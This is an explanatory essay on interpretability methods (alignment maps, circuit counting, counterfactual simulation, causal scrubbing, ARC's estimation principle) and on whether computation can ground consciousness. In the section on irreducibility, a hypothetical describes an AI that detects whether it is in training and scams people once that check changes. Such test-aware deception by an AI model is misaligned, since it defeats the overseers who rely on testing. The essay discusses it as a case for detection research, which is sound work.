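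Wu and colleagues also argued that explanations from alignment searches are useful because they let people predict and control what a network does. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but it gives weaker support to a claim about which algorithm the network runs, because people can also control the output through a parasite feature.

One possible response is to restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Such a limit would stop a map from amplifying a tiny difference until it changed the output. But rotations don't lengthen vectors, so the limit wouldn't exclude the parasite features they can produce.

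### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Several algorithms can fit the same network even when researchers don't use a learned alignment map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks so they could check the possible explanations almost exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms for this are "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The team listed 56 such formulas built from a few basic logical steps.

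The network had two hidden layers of three units each. In one approach, Méloux and colleagues looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate. In the other, they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of units whose values matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions.

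| Approach | What the team found in one network |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 159 mappings with 100% IIA, including some for each of the two algorithms |

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

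The totals overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but both could be right if the network contains two copies of a step. Two different algorithms that both score 100% are harder to reconcile. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that the team added, so researchers can make few different swaps to tell the algorithms apart. A richer task would give them more tests, but also more algorithms to consider. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

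Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria at once. They also take seriously the view that an explanation needs only to be useful for prediction and control, in which case it may not need to be unique. Someone who holds that view can use either XOR algorithm, but can't conclude that the network runs one rather than the other.

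### Control and competence

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that there is "no computation without abstraction", meaning that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after an invertible re-description. The theorem shows that almost any network can meet this condition for almost any algorithm that solves its task. They see this partly as good news. With an alignment map, a researcher can change one variable, such as "the shapes match", without changing the others. If such a map always exists, people can in principle control any successful network using concepts they understand.

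In practice, the necessary changes may be too complicated to find or carry out. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with another circuit for the same/different task. One part, D1, records whether the shapes match. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1.

No single part of this circuit records whether the faces match. But D1 and D2 agree exactly when the faces match, so a researcher can define B2 as "D1 and D2 agree" and B1 as D1. The original algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the circuit. But D1 has no effect on the output, so to set B1 to "different", the researcher has to change D1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that depends only on the faces and reverses the usual answer.

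Many people would deny that this circuit runs the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues share some of that doubt, but they point out that interventions can't justify it, because the re-described circuit gives the correct result for every possible change to B1 or B2. Asking whether the circuit represents the shapes as matching doesn't help either. On the account of representation they use, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. They argue that B1 meets all three conditions if we allow the more complicated interventions.

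They therefore turn to generalisation. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network or a person does, and tasks such as summarising a text have no exact boundaries. People usually want an explanation to help them predict behaviour in untested cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, she should also manage it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, the researchers should conclude that B2 stood at most for a match between faces, not for sameness in general.

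This gives Geiger and colleagues a reason to restrict alignment maps. If a variable appears only under a description that has little to do with how the network works, we have little reason to expect the network to treat a new kind of input the same way. Linear maps may be suitable because they stay closer to the network's own operations. But that is a claim about how particular networks process information and learn, and Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restriction may be quite different for artificial networks and brains.

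## Do mechanisms found in neural networks predict behaviour on new inputs?

Explanations of neural networks can also be tested against the strongest requirement of the predictive criterion, correct forecasts on out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability researchers rarely test their explanations this way. Researchers more often predict what an intervention will do.

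### From dollars to pounds

In the PriceTag task, a language model must determine whether an item's price lies between two limits, for instance whether $6.50 is between $5.00 and $8.00. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. P is true if the price is below the upper limit, Q is true if it is above the lower limit, and the answer is "yes" if both are true.

Suppose a network stores P along one direction in its activations, and its later layers use that direction to choose between "yes" and "no". Changing the prices from dollars to pounds doesn't change the later layers, so if the network still compares the numbers in the same way, it must store the result where those layers can use it. A researcher who located P with dollar prices can therefore look for it in the same place.

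A contrived alignment map lacks this support. It might infer the prompt's prices from the activations, compare them itself, and store the result in a coordinate that the network doesn't use. A pound sign changes the activations, and the network's performance doesn't depend on the map's calculation staying correct. This may be why Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on new names in an untrained model but not in a trained one.

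The argument assumes that the network handles both currencies with the same mechanism. It might handle pounds differently, or the mechanism might work less reliably on them. Then even a faithful map will give wrong forecasts for some pound prices. So it would help to know, for each new prompt, whether the same mechanism is still working.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this idea to predict when a model's answer is correct. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on five tasks:

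| Task | What the model has to do | Variable inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is between two limits | P and Q |
| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives an object | Whether that name comes first or second |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option |
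| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse |

Other researchers had already worked out algorithms for the first two tasks, but only parts of the mechanism for the other three. Huang and colleagues located the variables with distributed alignment search, using linear maps and familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answers. Writing the prices in PriceTag in pounds lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, and adding typos lowered it to 80%.

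Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether a variable from a new prompt still does its job when they move it into a familiar one. For PriceTag, it could work like this:

1. Run the model on a pound prompt, such as £6.50 with limits of £5 and £8. P should be true.
2. Choose a dollar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as $9.50 with limits of $4 and $8. The answer is "no", because P is false.
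3. Run the dollar prompt again with P copied from the pound run. The answer should change to "yes".
4. Repeat with other dollar prompts, and test Q in the same way.

The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer. A low score suggests the model didn't compute the variable in its usual way, so its answer to the pound prompt is less likely to be right.

The second method, *value probing*, takes less computation. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read a variable's value, such as whether P is true or false, from the model's activations. If the classifier is confident about the value on a new prompt, they predict that the model's answer is right. If the activations fall between the groups the classifier learned, or far outside them, they predict that the answer is wrong.

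They compared these methods with two older ones. One uses the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. The other trains a probe on right and wrong answers to predict correctness directly from the activations, usually those at the end of the prompt.

Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was *AUC-ROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first number in each cell below is for familiar prompts and the second is for changed ones. The confidence figures are the best of four versions in each case.

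| Change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: pounds instead of dollars | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Indirect objects: Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL: labels in Japanese | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| RAVEL: examples only from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
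| MMLU: a misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The probe was the best predictor for dollar prices but did little better than guessing for pounds, while counterfactual simulation's score fell by only 0.05. Huang and colleagues made ten such changes, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight. On average, it improved on earlier methods by about 14%.

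Even when the team trained a probe in the right place, on P and Q instead of on the end of the prompt, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.69 when prices were in pounds. One likely reason is that the probe is separate from the network and learned from dollar prices, whereas counterfactual simulation uses the network's own later layers to read the variable. This fits the argument that a mapping should carry over to new inputs if it uses the network's own encoding.

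Counterfactual simulation helped most when the change was large. In one version of RAVEL, the prompt begins with two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of answers right, and the best confidence score predicted correctness as well as counterfactual simulation did (both 0.93). With examples from Suriname, the model got 72% right, and the confidence score predicted correctness less well (0.74), while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

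The results weren't uniform. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, probably because questions on law and algebra share little more than their multiple-choice format. When the team reworded the indirect-object task, a probe of activity outside the algorithm's variable scored 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a probe of the variable itself.

Variables with a high IIA usually predicted correctness better, but some in early layers had an IIA close to 100% and still predicted it poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An alignment can therefore pass intervention tests without helping much to predict where the model will fail.

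Their result is also limited to predicting whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give, how it will phrase its reply, or what it will do on another task. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt first, so it is closer to checking an answer than forecasting one. The search also can't begin until somebody proposes an algorithm, and nobody has one as simple as P and Q for a model that plans a research project or negotiates a contract.

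### A good sign can be a bad cause

Li and colleagues wanted to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs using only its activity on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in properly nested order, such as (()), or had unequal numbers. A network could therefore get every training string right by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The team withheld strings such as ))((, which the two rules classify differently because they have equal numbers but aren't properly nested.

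Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third group classified strings by the first bracket alone, although this rule would have misclassified half the unbalanced strings in training. Li and colleagues think these networks had learned this rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only for familiar strings. If so, a correct account of how such a network handles familiar strings would give wrong predictions for new ones.

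The team then looked at the networks' *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each earlier position in a string. In some networks, a head treated positions where more brackets had closed than opened differently from other positions. Networks with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new ones, so the pattern helped to predict which rule a network would follow.

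But when Li and colleagues forced all the heads to attend equally to every earlier position, networks with heads that had consistently attended most to the positions that broke the nesting rule became worse at applying it. Networks with heads that had switched between the two kinds of position, depending on how the string ended, became better at applying the rule, so the attention pattern that predicted the rule had been interfering with it.

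The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so tests on those strings alone would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered. The networks may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar inputs. Seeing no effect after removing a part is therefore weak evidence that the part is unimportant on other inputs.

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even if the pattern used to predict it isn't part of the mechanism. But their method relied on comparing hundreds of networks trained on one task, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model. The method also supports only the claim that a network will follow the nesting rule, not a claim about which internal steps carry it out.

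### Olympiad problems with new numbers

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a contest to make similar forecasts about the mathematical reasoning of more capable models. Contestants predict whether a model that has correctly solved an olympiad-level problem will still succeed on altered versions of it. If the problem is to find a length in a triangle with given sides, for instance, an altered version might have different side lengths. Contestants can use the model's internal activity as evidence.

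The organisers tested two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, on a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe trained on the model's internal activations was right up to 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Neither method identifies the algorithm the model uses, so these results show that the task is hard, but not that knowing the mechanism can't help.

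Li and colleagues mention a more successful forecast by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also from 2026. Gurnee's team inspected attention patterns in a language model doing a counting task and used them to predict a specific way it would fail. They then built a "visual illusion" for the model that confirmed their explanation. This is good evidence for the explanation, because a vague or mistaken one would probably not have led them to a particular new failure.

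Such cases are still rare. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an AI agent's inputs keep changing as it acts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures to generalise is a significant challenge for current methods.

### Simulating a neuron from a description

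Researchers can also score an explanation of a single part of a network by its predictions. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI asked one language model to describe what made a neuron in another model active. They then gave only the description to a simulator, also a language model, which predicted the neuron's activity on each word of other texts. If the description was "words about weather", the simulator should predict high activity for "storm" and low activity for "table". The closer its predictions were to the real activity, the higher the description scored.

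Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at the AI company Goodfire, published a more optimistic account of neurons in October 2026. One of his examples is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both fox faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata redescribed it as a detector of pointed things. This description also fits the neuron's responses to cat faces and pool tables, and its lack of response to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

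According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In the blog post *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a preliminary estimate of about 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. This estimate counts a neuron's two "poles" separately. Mowshowitz warns against reading these figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because they don't measure the same thing. Even when a neuron has one main meaning, a description of it may not be enough to predict its exact activity.

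Predicting the activity of single neurons may not be enough to predict the network's behaviour. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. To discover this, someone with good descriptions of both neurons would still need to know how later layers use the combination.

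### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, a method Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of how several parts of a network work together. The explanation has to specify which features of the input each part depends on. Researchers then replace a part's activity with its activity on another input that shares those features. If the explanation is right, these swaps should hardly affect the network's performance.

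Suppose a researcher thinks that one attention head in a bracket-checking network matters only because it detects whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both (()) and ()() do, so she can replace the head's activity on the first string with its activity on the second. If the network's performance collapses after many such swaps, the head must also have been passing on other information that the network needs.

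Redwood applied the method to a bracket checker and to a small language model that continues repeated patterns. In both cases, a plausible initial explanation accounted for only part of the network's performance, and the researchers had to refine it. The same problem affects larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers can find a pathway that contributes to a behaviour and still miss others that also contribute.

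A high score means little if the explanation is vague. An explanation claiming that every part of the network depends on every detail of the input allows swaps of activity only between identical inputs. Those swaps change nothing, so the explanation would get a perfect score. Researchers usually take both inputs from the same dataset, so even a specific explanation with a high score might fail on a new kind of input. Counterfactual simulation uses similar swaps but takes one of the two inputs from the new kind.

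### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes a different standard. The usual way to estimate a network's average output over all the inputs it might receive is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC thinks that someone who understands the network's structure should be able to estimate this average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation.

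For example, suppose a unit receives a number *z* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs max(0, *z*). Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without running the unit. Averaging 10,000 random runs instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

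ARC calls its general conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Let *M* be a network, and let ε set the precision, so that random sampling uses 1/ε² runs. The principle requires an estimator that takes about as long as those runs and is given an explanation of the network no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description. Its error must satisfy

average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average variance of *M*'s output

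The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose an estimator's only structural information is a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. It then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the others to give 1 as well.

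ARC's first version of the principle allowed the explanation to just state the average. The estimator would then be accurate without using anything about how the network works, much as a list of labels can make a rock seem to follow an automaton. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, *c* and *x*. The estimator has to give the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, and the explanation is usually too short to list the average for every *c*. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't require the explanation to be understandable to people.

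*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports the best results so far. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages, variances and correlations of the units' activity, including correlations among three or more units. They proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and certain kinds of unit, the method can reach a given high accuracy n times as fast as sampling, where n is the number of units per layer.

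In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was even greater for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as *N* random runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, whereas sampling is almost useless for events that rare.

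Deeper networks are harder for methods like ARC's. ARC sponsored a 2026 contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks, and its first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant reports first trying a method that calculates correlations between units, which did worse than ordinary sampling. The contestant then switched to a refined kind of sampling, which scored 23 times better. For the second phase, the organisers chose wider networks with half as many layers, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

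All these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. Training can create complicated correlations among many units, which ARC's current method would miss. ARC hopes to track them by updating an explanation alongside the network at every step of training, but hasn't yet shown how to do this for networks in general. The matching sampling principle gives a clear standard for explanations, but no one has met it for a trained language model.

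### Is it cheaper just to run the network?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on an online forum, argues that it may be impossible to predict an advanced AI's behaviour in detail without running it. The argument relies on *computational irreducibility*, the idea that for some systems, no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps and still predict later states. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, but ecologists often can't make similar forecasts for an ecosystem, because its species interact in many ways and create new conditions for one another.

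The essay argues that an advanced AI agent and its surroundings will probably be like an ecosystem, in that the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do in a given environment will be to run it there, even for someone with full access to its activations. It compares attempts to understand large networks in detail to the Human Brain Project, which spent heavily on simulating a brain from individual neurons up and, in the essay's view, failed for this reason.

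Irreducible systems can still be predictable in broad terms. The essay acknowledges that physicists can predict a gas's pressure without following each molecule, and that ecologists can predict roughly which trees will make up a forest without knowing which one will fill a particular gap. It suggests that only such coarse predictions about advanced AI are likely to hold up in new situations, and that they will probably be limited in scope.

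A commenter named Erik replied that coarse predictions may be all that people need, and that details of a network's workings could help make them. Nobody can predict every move of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, without running it. But if researchers found that a network searches through possible moves and gives high values to positions where it is clearly winning, they could reasonably forecast, before it had played a game, that it would play well.

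The essay also doesn't prove that trained networks are irreducible. Even if they are, running a network can be a poor way to predict its behaviour. One run may be enough to find out what an agent does in one situation, but estimating the chance of a one-in-a-billion failure would take billions of runs and a way to choose realistic situations. Huang and colleagues also ran the model on each new prompt, but then used its internal activity to judge an answer they treated as unverified.

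Test runs are least informative when an AI behaves differently because it is being tested. Erik imagines researchers finding a computation inside an AI that seems to check whether the AI is still in a training environment. When they change the result of that check, the AI starts trying to scam the people it deals with. They couldn't predict its exact actions after release, but they would have good reason not to release it. Erik calls this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but points out that the irreducibility argument doesn't rule it out.

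## Can a description chosen for its predictions ground consciousness?

An engineer who wants to know when a network will fail can use whichever description of it predicts best, and a colleague with a different task can choose another. Consciousness doesn't seem to leave room for this kind of choice. If someone has a headache, it hurts however a scientist describes their brain. Some critics of computational functionalism, on which the right computation is enough for consciousness, base an argument on this contrast:

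1. Whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.
2. Which computation a system performs does depend on how someone describes it.
3. So being conscious can't consist in performing a computation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because the same fact can't both depend on a description and be independent of it. Most computational functionalists reply that computation doesn't depend on an observer, and the predictive criterion looks like a good way to show this. A few reply instead that consciousness does depend on an observer.

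### An alien examines the hardware

Euan McLean has made the argument in a series of online essays. In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, he reports that his confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80% to about 30% after he also examined the arguments for it and found them weak.

McLean imagines scanning a person's brain in extreme detail and simulating its physics on a cluster of computer chips. A separate program turns the results into a video of what the person is seeing. An alien has unlimited computing power and completely understands physics and consciousness, but knows nothing about human conventions. It gets the chips without the video program and has to work out what experience, if any, they are producing.

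McLean thinks the alien would fail. It would have to guess whether the charges in the chips stand for whole numbers or decimals, and in which order to read the digits. It might conclude that the chips were simulating the weather, or ignore the charges and study the chips' heat instead. McLean argues that if the experience belonged to the chips alone, an ideal investigator should be able to find it there.

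The predictive criterion helps the alien more than this suggests. The alien can choose a way of reading the charges, forecast the chips' next states, and reject any reading whose forecasts fail or that leaves the alien doing all the computing. If it read the digits in the wrong order, smooth changes would look like random jumps, and it would need a much more complicated rule to predict them. With unlimited computing power, it could try every format.

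It might still not discover what the chips represent. Suppose a program keeps repeating two steps:

new *v* = old *v* − *x*/100

new *x* = old *x* + new *v*/100

The program simulates a weight bouncing on a spring if *x* is the weight's position and *v* its velocity. It equally well simulates charge flowing back and forth in a circuit if *x* is the charge and *v* the current. A computational functionalist can say that the alien doesn't need to know which of these the program simulates because, on this view, experience depends on the structure of the computation and not on what the computation is about.

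McLean answers that one structure might fit brains having different experiences, such as one thinking about the Roman Empire and one enjoying a sandwich. If so, the structure couldn't determine the experience. That would be a serious problem, but McLean doesn't show that two such brains could share all their transitions. Stoica's relabelled computers come closest to an example, but in most of those cases the decoder would have to do the computing itself.

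### Does computation need a mapmaker?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner goes further and argues that there is no computation without a conscious being to interpret it. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), isn't speaking for the company.

Lerchner accepts that a circuit can settle at 5 volts by itself, but he thinks someone has to decide that this voltage and others near it count as one symbol from a finite list. He calls this step *alphabetization* and the person who takes it the *mapmaker*. When a wire goes from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the circuit physically changes but the computation doesn't, because the mapmaker has counted both voltages as the same symbol.

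Lerchner also argues that a mapmaker must be conscious. To have the concept of red, someone has to see red things and extract what those experiences have in common. A program that sorts pictures by colour finds only a dense region in a space of numbers. In his view, computation depends on concepts and concepts depend on consciousness, so computation can't produce consciousness.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. With different keys, a person can read the series as a melody, as the same melody backwards, or as a stream of share prices. He uses this example against Piccinini, who holds that a mechanism's own organisation determines which of its states count as digits.

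Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that such labels are arbitrary, but they distinguish naming a state from identifying it by what it does. Whether a voltage opens the next gate doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it "1" or "C sharp". Unlike a name, a claim about what will happen if someone changes the voltage can be wrong about the circuit. If the next gate responds identically to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the reason for grouping them comes from the circuit itself. A melody is also the easiest kind of thing to relabel, because it is a single fixed series.

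Alex Bogdan has objected that Lerchner's claim about concepts risks settling the issue by definition, because it assumes that nothing can have a genuine concept without being conscious. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that describing something as a computation requires a conscious being. Describing an orbit with Newton's laws also requires a conscious being, but the planets were in orbit long before anyone described them.

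Lerchner separately argues that the meaning of a computation has no effects, so it can't produce experience. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of any pain, and it would switch in the same way if its symbols meant nothing. But neurons also fire when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner replies that in living things experience is part of the physical process. A functionalist can say that this is also true of a chip, if experience consists in the pattern of causes rather than in what the symbols mean.

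He also points out that a chip simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. Ma and Kanai reply that glucose can't exist without the right chemistry, but the dispute is over whether consciousness also requires a particular chemistry.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner against accounts like Piccinini's. They argue that if two physically different machines perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and someone has to identify which systems belong to it. The last step doesn't follow. Triangularity is also abstract, but a roof and a slice of toast can both have three sides without an observer. Bishop and Nasuto are more convincing when they warn that "predictive accuracy is not ontological identity", as the astronomer's program for Mars illustrates.

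Even a sound version of the argument wouldn't rule out conscious digital machines. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists the triviality problem among objections to computational functionalism that leave this possibility open. McLean agrees, since some non-computational physical property might make a machine conscious. Lerchner accepts that a machine with the right physical makeup could be conscious, but denies that running any algorithm could make it conscious.

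### Facts that are relative to a choice

If two people fix the same mapping and take the same measurements, they will get the same score for how well it predicts the system, whatever result they hoped for. The labels for Putnam's rock fail to predict its behavior no matter who tests them. Computation is therefore less arbitrary than Searle's wall example made it seem.

But people also have to decide which mappings to compare. They choose what to record, how much error to accept in return for less work, and what they want to predict. As in the ε-machine example, a different record of the same device can have a different best predictor. And the same circuit can count as an AND-gate or an OR-gate, with the same predicted voltages in both cases.

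A supporter of the predictive criterion can build these choices into the claim. "Given these measurements and this much computing time, this description predicts best" is true or false for everybody. Similarly, a train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and is stationary relative to the seat. Both are facts, and there is no further fact about how fast the passenger is really moving.

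Consciousness doesn't seem to depend on how a system is described. Whether a headache hurts doesn't depend on whether someone records voltages or temperatures. So the critics can drop the claim that computation depends on an observer and rely on the weaker claim that the computation a system performs is relative to a choice of measurements and penalties. Their argument works just as well. To resist it, a functionalist has to show that one choice is special, accept that every successful description may come with its own experience, or give up the idea that consciousness is independent of how people describe the system.

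### Can a person's own reports decide?

McLean illustrates the problem with two philosophers, René and Daniel, who have each built a machine to detect experiences. Both are functionalists, but they map brain states to computations differently, so their machines print different descriptions of what the same person is experiencing. McLean says at least one description must be wrong, because the person is having a particular experience.

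An obvious way to find out who is wrong is to ask the person. On the right mapping, the computation's inputs should correspond to what the person's eyes and ears take in, and its outputs to what the person says and does. This demanding predictive test rules out far more readings of a brain than an isolated series of states could, and it gives no support to any reading of a rock.

The test identifies only the computation that controls what the person says. The same brain might carry out another computation that never affects speech, and the test doesn't show that this other computation lacks experience. People have vivid dreams while almost cut off from the outside world, which suggests that an experience doesn't have to show in behaviour at the time. McLean has conceded that he has no good answer to the suggestion that one brain contains several experiences, each unaware of the others, except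 that it is unintuitive and needlessly complicated.

Reports are also weak evidence for anyone who doubts functionalism. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person keeps saying that nothing has changed, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to think experience would survive. Eric Schwitzgebel has pointed out that the people Chalmers wants to convince don't trust what a person made of chips says about being conscious, so they need not trust the half-replaced person either.

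### Merging states that behave alike

In *Canonical Functionalism* (2026), Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma try to define a system's computational structure without relying on anyone's interpretation. They do this by ignoring any internal difference that could never affect what the system does.

Suppose a desk lamp has a button and a hidden counter. Each press advances the counter by one, except that it goes from 3 back to 0. The lamp is on when the counter is at 1 or 3.

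| Counter | Lamp now | After one press | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | on | off | on |
| 1 | on | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off |

The rows for 0 and 2 are the same, and they would stay the same however many columns we added. So would the rows for 1 and 3. Kanai and Ma therefore merge each pair, which leaves a lamp with two states. In general, let *b*(*s*, *w*) be the output of a system that starts in state *s* and then receives the series of inputs *w*. States *s* and *t* merge if

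*b*(*s*, *w*) = *b*(*t*, *w*) for every possible series *w*

The merged states, with the transitions between them, are the system's *canonical functional structure*. Two systems that would give the same outputs for every series of inputs have the same structure, apart from the names of the states. A lamp with no counter has the same structure as this one. The idea is close to the causal states of computational mechanics.

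### What fixes the interface?

The result depends on what counts as an input or an output. Suppose the desk lamp also has a red light inside its base that comes on only when the counter is at 3. One press turns the red light on if the counter is at 2, but not if it is at 0. If the red light counts as an output, no two states merge and the lamp has four states, rather than the two it has if the light doesn't count.

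The lamp's buyer would ignore the red light, but a repairer wouldn't. Brains raise the same question of what counts as an output. The interface could be a person's skin and muscles, the nerves that enter and leave the brain, or the edge of one brain area. If everything measurable counts as an output, the structure just restates the physics, as an ε-machine does when we record everything.

Kanai and Ma see another drawback. If only outside behaviour matters, a machine that looks up every response in a table has the same structure as one that works the responses out. In Kanai and Ma (2026), *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, they therefore add what happens inside a system when someone intervenes on its parts. Their example is a device with two stored digits, *x* and *y*, and an input digit *u*. It shows *x*, and at each step it updates both digits at once:

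new *x* = old *y*

new *y* = 1 if exactly one of old *x* and *u* is 1, otherwise 0

If both digits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the device shows 0, 0, 1, 0. If someone holds *y* at 0 throughout, it shows 0, 0, 0, 0. An "unfolded" circuit can produce the same outputs for a limited number of steps by using a new pair of parts for each step, but it has no single part that stores *y*. To get the same effect as holding *y* at 0, someone would have to hold a different part at 0 at each step. A table of stored outputs doesn't need anything that corresponds to *y*. The three devices behave alike from the outside, but Kanai and Ma's new structure distinguishes them.

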